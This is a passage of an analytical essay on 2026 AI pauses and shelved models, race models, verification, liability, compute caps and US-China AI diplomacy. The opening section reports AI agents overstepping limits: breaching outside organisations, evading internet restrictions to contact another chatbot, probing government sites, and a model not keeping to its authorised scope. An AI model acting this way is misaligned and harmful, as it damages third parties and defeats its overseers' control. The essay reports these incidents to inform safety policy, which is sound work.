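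Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI took a broader step in September, when it paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause came after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

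OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

Meta's delay is harder to assess. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so the delay also served as an argument that companies can be trusted to restrain themselves.

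It is hard to tell how much these decisions hurt OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI was holding back. But both companies had presumably been preparing those models for months, so the launches aren't evidence that they gained from OpenAI's pause. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. On 29 September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

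A single two-week pause should do a developer little lasting damage, since it would lose only about 4% of its growth rate even if it stopped all work for two weeks every year. Withholding a finished model could do more harm, because the developer has already paid for the training and customers may sign contracts with a competitor.

### Did the companies act on their values?

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that they did. OpenAI reportedly acted on internal tests rather than waiting for the model to cause harm after release. Several people at the company presumably also believed that releasing it would be wrong.

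But the company also had selfish reasons. A break-in has an identifiable victim who can sue, and a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack before the September pause. A bank also has little use for an agent that ignores the bank's limits. In that case, caution helps a developer compete for customers, and OpenAI could have withheld the model without giving up any advantage it expected to keep.

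A third possibility is that the pauses changed very little. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack, and the next serious incident followed within three weeks. Stopping for a few weeks didn't solve the problem, though the summer's safeguards may have prevented other incidents or helped OpenAI notice this one.

Research on less famous systems gives some idea of why organisations usually abandon them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of these, people were already using it. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the decisions. Public criticism contributed to about half, and legal or regulatory concerns to about two-fifths.

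Chappidi and Singh found very different reasons when they surveyed people who work on AI. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical and practical difficulties in development were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, and a shortage of money, skills or computing power in nine. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three, and legal concerns in one.

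The database collects scandals, so it contains many ethical objections, and the survey is small and relies on volunteers. But together they suggest that outsiders may see dropping a project as a moral decision when insiders remember that it was too expensive or didn't work. When Stanford withdrew a language model called Alpaca, critics had complained about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson gave the cost of running it as a factor.

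Competition can also lead an organisation to abandon a project. One survey respondent described an attempt to build a language model that could compete with those of the large companies. The organisation didn't have enough computing power or data, and found it easier to buy a model. An organisation that buys a model has less say over the values trained into it.

Developers often return to AI systems they have abandoned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept selling the rest. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to return to a project once they had more time or staff. If GPT-6.1 Astra follows this pattern, OpenAI will eventually release a modified version, which could mean either that it fixed the fault or that it was no longer willing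 to wait for a fix.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer could make its next pause much more informative by announcing in advance which test results would end it. Outside evaluators could then check whether the model had passed before training resumed, and whether similar incidents became less common afterwards. If the developer resumed without meeting its own conditions, the pause would have done little more than delay training.

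Fear of liability should produce more restraint where someone can easily sue. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted within weeks of their agents breaking into other organisations' computers. Someone who has slowly come to rely on a chatbot's moral judgement would find it much harder to sue. If developers also gave up popular features to protect such people, and accepted losing users, fear of lawsuits would be a poor explanation of their restraint.

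The best evidence would come from how a company acts when holding back starts to help its rivals. Suppose a competitor releases a model with the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's customers start switching to it. Waiting until its own model was fixed would be strong evidence that OpenAI valued safety for more than its commercial benefits. If OpenAI released the model with the fault, competition would probably have overridden that value, and the exception OpenAI wrote in 2025 might even permit the release.

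## Could rivals be bound by agreements, law and verification?

If a rule required every rival to withhold a model with the same fault, OpenAI could withhold its own without losing customers to them. The fine on long shifts in the haulage example is a rule of this kind. It works only if breaking it is less profitable than keeping it, which depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught.

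An owner who doesn't care about tired drivers gains £5,000 a month by cheating, so a monthly fine of £6,000 is enough to deter her if inspectors catch every cheat. If they catch only half, she expects to pay £3,000 and will cheat, so the town would have to raise the fine above £10,000. She also has to believe that the fine will stop her rival, because once he allows long shifts, she loses £3,000 a month by not doing the same. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. It deters cheats and reassures people who would keep the rule if others did.

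### A race in which precautions slow a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of what happens without such a rule. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

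A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both took complete precautions, each would win half the time and nobody would cause a disaster, so each could expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The added risk of disaster lowers that payoff by only about 0.005, because the team would have won only half the time. So both teams cut their precautions.

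The two teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. A further cut of 0.01 would still raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, but a win is now safe only half the time, so the gain is 0.005, which equals the loss from the added risk. The result is a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each, half of what each would get if both took complete precautions. Both teams would benefit from an agreement to do that, but each would have a reason to break it.

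Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that probably won't win has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take big risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust.

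Information can make things worse, a result that surprised the researchers. Suppose everyone knows that one of two bitter rivals leads by 0.2. If the leader's safety level is above 0.2, the other team can overtake it by dropping all its own precautions. The leader therefore stays at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can take more precautions without being overtaken, and the chance falls to 40%.

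These percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race with one winner and assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety research has made AI more useful. But it shows that two teams can both want safety and still end up with a large risk.

### When it helps to know more about a rival

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by much more.

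States that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes a race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. They mention that Albert Einstein, who had supported American work on the atomic bomb, later said he would not have done so had he known Germany would fail to build one.

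A race is likely to be more decisive when researchers are improving an existing technology than when they are still looking for an idea that works. AI developers mostly build on their own earlier models, so publishing exactly how close they are to each other could be risky. An inspector who reports only whether a company has kept a rule would avoid some of this danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. This is compatible with the finding that news of a close rival can provoke a team that has promised nothing, because a team that has promised to slow down needs some way of knowing that its rival has slowed down as well.

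*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If executives behave the same way, an agreement is most likely to break down when one company starts losing, even if nobody involved is especially reckless. But a game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how a company with lawyers and a board would behave.

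*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more hopeful result for some rival states. When they are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### How far can rivals disarm?

No higher authority can force the United States or China to keep an agreement, so each has to prefer keeping it to breaking it. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They can limit their arms without a world government, but if they disarm too far, one of them gains by suddenly rearming and attacking. Fearon calls this limit on disarmament the war constraint. Having to keep paying for arms held for deterrence also makes peace less attractive, which can push both sides to arm more.

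Suppose that a state needs twice as many missiles as its rival to win a war, and that it can build 50 before the rival notices. If both have 60, a cheat can reach 110, which is less than twice 60. If both have 40, a cheat can reach 90 and win. So both can safely cut to a little over 50. If inspectors can detect cheating after ten missiles, both can cut to a little over ten. Better verification therefore catches more cheats and also allows deeper cuts.

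By this reasoning, a promise to stop training AI models is easy to reverse. Each side keeps its chips, data and engineers and could start again within days. A limit on the number of chips would take much longer to undo, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Better defences could also allow deeper cuts in weapons. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, found that states do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. But as attack gets easier, welfare first falls and then rises again. If attack has a very large advantage, a modest improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

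### Making second place less painful

Another approach is to reduce what a competitor loses by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a promise by AI companies to share any extremely large profits. The promise has much the same effect as lowering enmity. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

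One weakness is that the winner has to pay after it has won, when it may be too powerful for anyone to sue. Money also won't satisfy a state that fears conquest.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain that works without a court to enforce it. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. Each has a reason to continue, because the leader can stop sharing if the other cheats. When being ahead is very valuable, though, the bargain works only if the gap between them is the right size. For AI, this would mean deciding what the United States could safely share with China. Each government would also have to believe that the shared discoveries would not help the other win the race.

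### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Although Altman and Musk praised pacing in general, Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the evaluators.

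A company that slows down alone loses ground, but an equal slowdown by all companies would preserve their relative positions, which matter most in a race. The benefit could be large, because each developer could then do safety work without worrying that a rival was using the time to overtake it.

A single company can undo an agreement by breaking it. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreed pace, the chance that all five do is 59%. Firms that agree to delay products may also break competition law, which normally treats such agreements as a way of cheating customers. A government would probably have to authorise the agreement or impose the pace itself.

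Evaluators can tell each company whether the others are keeping their promises, but companies can limit what becomes public, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's evidence. Evaluators who work inside a company by invitation may also hesitate to publish something that would end their access. These problems would be smaller if a law guaranteed evaluators access and someone other than the company paid them.

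### Audits under the White House accord

The White House has adopted a milder form of outside checking. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an agreement with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

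On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House statement reproduced in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) adds that the companies will publish a timeline for controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

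These measures respond to the summer's break-ins. They make directors more likely to learn about a dangerous model and less able to claim later that they didn't know. But none of the milestones limits how fast a company may train new models, and a company that misses one would be embarrassed but not fined.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so stricter rules for auditors might bring it business, but the history of accounting supports her concern. After auditors missed huge frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but there is no equivalent for AI auditors yet.

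### Liability and law

Liability lowers the payoff of causing a disaster. In the example of two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, suppose a winner who causes a disaster must pay a penalty worth half as much as a safe win. Both teams then raise their safety from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If the penalty is worth as much as a safe win, both teams take full precautions.

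A company can't pay a penalty larger than its assets, and nobody could collect one after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Liability should therefore work best for moderate harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could extend its reach somewhat by requiring developers to buy insurance, since insurers would have a reason to check developers' precautions before anything went wrong.

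Several laws impose duties before any harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws help most by making it illegal for a company to ignore its published safety plan, which companies were previously free to do.

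California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in almost $1 billion a week, so it might accept the fine to release a model a few days earlier. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, which would be $1.5 billion for this developer, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The EU has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

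European law also binds American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, so European firms compete there against rivals with the same duties. The law does much less to control a model that a company uses only to improve its next one.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Developers train AI models on specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. Governments could register each chip at the factory, inspect large data centres and cap the computing power any developer may use for one model. If inspectors could find the chips, a cap would remove the advantage of breaking an agreement on the pace of development.

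Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check randomly chosen chips to see whether their snapshots match the record. If a company secretly used 500 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500.

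This works only for chips that inspectors know about. A state could hide a data centre, smuggle chips into it or tamper with the part that saves the snapshots. A large data centre uses enough electricity to be conspicuous, but a smaller one may look like any other warehouse.

A fixed cap would also weaken over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year. If that continues, a model trained under the same cap three years from now could match one that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers would object each time. Compute limits are therefore better suited to delaying a technology for a few years than to holding it back permanently.

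The United States already restricts chip exports, but it does so to keep its lead over China, not to limit both countries. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

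A wider lead could make the leader safer if it used the extra time for precautions, as in the race model. But the restrictions may also raise enmity and push China to develop chips that foreign inspectors cannot count. A joint limit would also require knowing where chips are, so the American licensing system might one day help verify an agreement. China would presumably want equal access to information about American data centres.

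### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The US calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

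An incident channel reduces the danger that one government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. A government might still stay silent if a report would reveal a weakness or a secret project.

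At Shenzhen in November the leaders went slightly further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A promise is hard to enforce when each side describes it differently.

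A promise that weapons will wait for a person's approval would be hard to verify. A drone that waits looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. The temptation to remove it would be greatest during a war, when waiting even a few seconds might lose a battle. The promise may still influence how engineers design weapons in peacetime, which would make it slower to abandon.

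Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The race model predicts the least caution in this situation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the November summit brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

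### AI systems as negotiators and inspectors

AI itself might make agreements easier. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, set out a research programme on how AI could help people understand each other, communicate, make credible commitments and build institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for deal-making before the fastest period of progress begins, so that people already trust the tools when they need them.

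A negotiating system could search thousands of possible bargains for one that both sides prefer to racing. For example, it might find that one country cares most about military uses and the other about access to chips. But it can't help if no such bargain exists.

An AI inspector could be more valuable, because it might check compliance without revealing too much. Two rivals could jointly examine an AI system and install it in both countries' data centres. It would read secret training records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then delete everything it had read, which a human inspector can't do. Neither side would learn how far along the other was.

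Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, and researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a model is hiding its aims. One side might also plant a flaw in the inspector or feed it false records. Dafoe and his colleagues warn that better cooperation isn't always good for everyone, since companies could use the same tools to fix prices and governments could use them to make threats more credible.

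### The case against slowing down

Trump is the most powerful opponent of binding limits. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to global rules at the November summit, while Xi called for coordination on safety. In Sputnik's summary, Trump's view is that the United States can't let China take the lead.

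The race model supports part of this argument. Suppose two equally capable teams choose safety levels of 0.9 and 0.3. The reckless team wins because it is faster, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The careful team's caution lost it the race without reducing the risk. Anyone who thinks American developers are more careful than Chinese ones therefore has a reason to oppose rules that bind only the Americans.

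This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a joint limit with inspectors, which would also slow the reckless team. China might cheat, as a supporter of racing can answer, and that is a reason to compare the speed of detection with the size of the lead. If inspectors would discover cheating within a month and the leader is six months ahead, the leader can respond before it loses its position.

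People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Suppose racing gives the United States a 90% chance of leading and a 20% chance of disaster, while slowing down gives it a 60% chance of leading and a 5% chance of disaster. An American leader who values a safe Chinese victory half as much as a safe American one should be indifferent between the two. A leader who values it less should race, and one who values it more should slow down. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about policy.

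*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy, which leaves the public less able to debate the risks. It warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If so, racing would make the probabilities worse than a simple comparison assumes.

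### Safety or self-government?

In the race model, a safe win counts as a complete success even if the winner takes all power. Most of the instruments have the same limitation. An auditor who checks whether models enter systems without permission would approve a police drone that obeys an unelected ruler. Liability helps people who can show an injury, but a citizen whose vote has gradually stopped mattering has nobody to sue. A slower pace gives people time to protect self-government but doesn't ensure that they will.

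Besides protecting safety, limits on computing power could make it harder for one company or country to dominate, if governments used them to cap each one's share of the world's chips. But the same system could also concentrate power, because whoever decides who may use the chips could favour allies and deny them to opponents. An elected legislature or several countries together would therefore have to control the system.

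Rules that require human judgement protect self-government and other wider values more directly. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 while letting licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. All therapists in the state face the same rule, so none loses clients to a local rival by following it. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is much weaker protection, because one loyal officer could satisfy it by approving orders to an army of drones.

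Two rival states could agree to keep a minimum number of human soldiers and police, so that neither fell behind by depending on its citizens. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count soldiers than to examine software. But a ruler who wants to stop depending on his citizens has no reason to sign, and his rival may not care how he treats them. Citizens would therefore have to demand such an agreement while their governments still need them.
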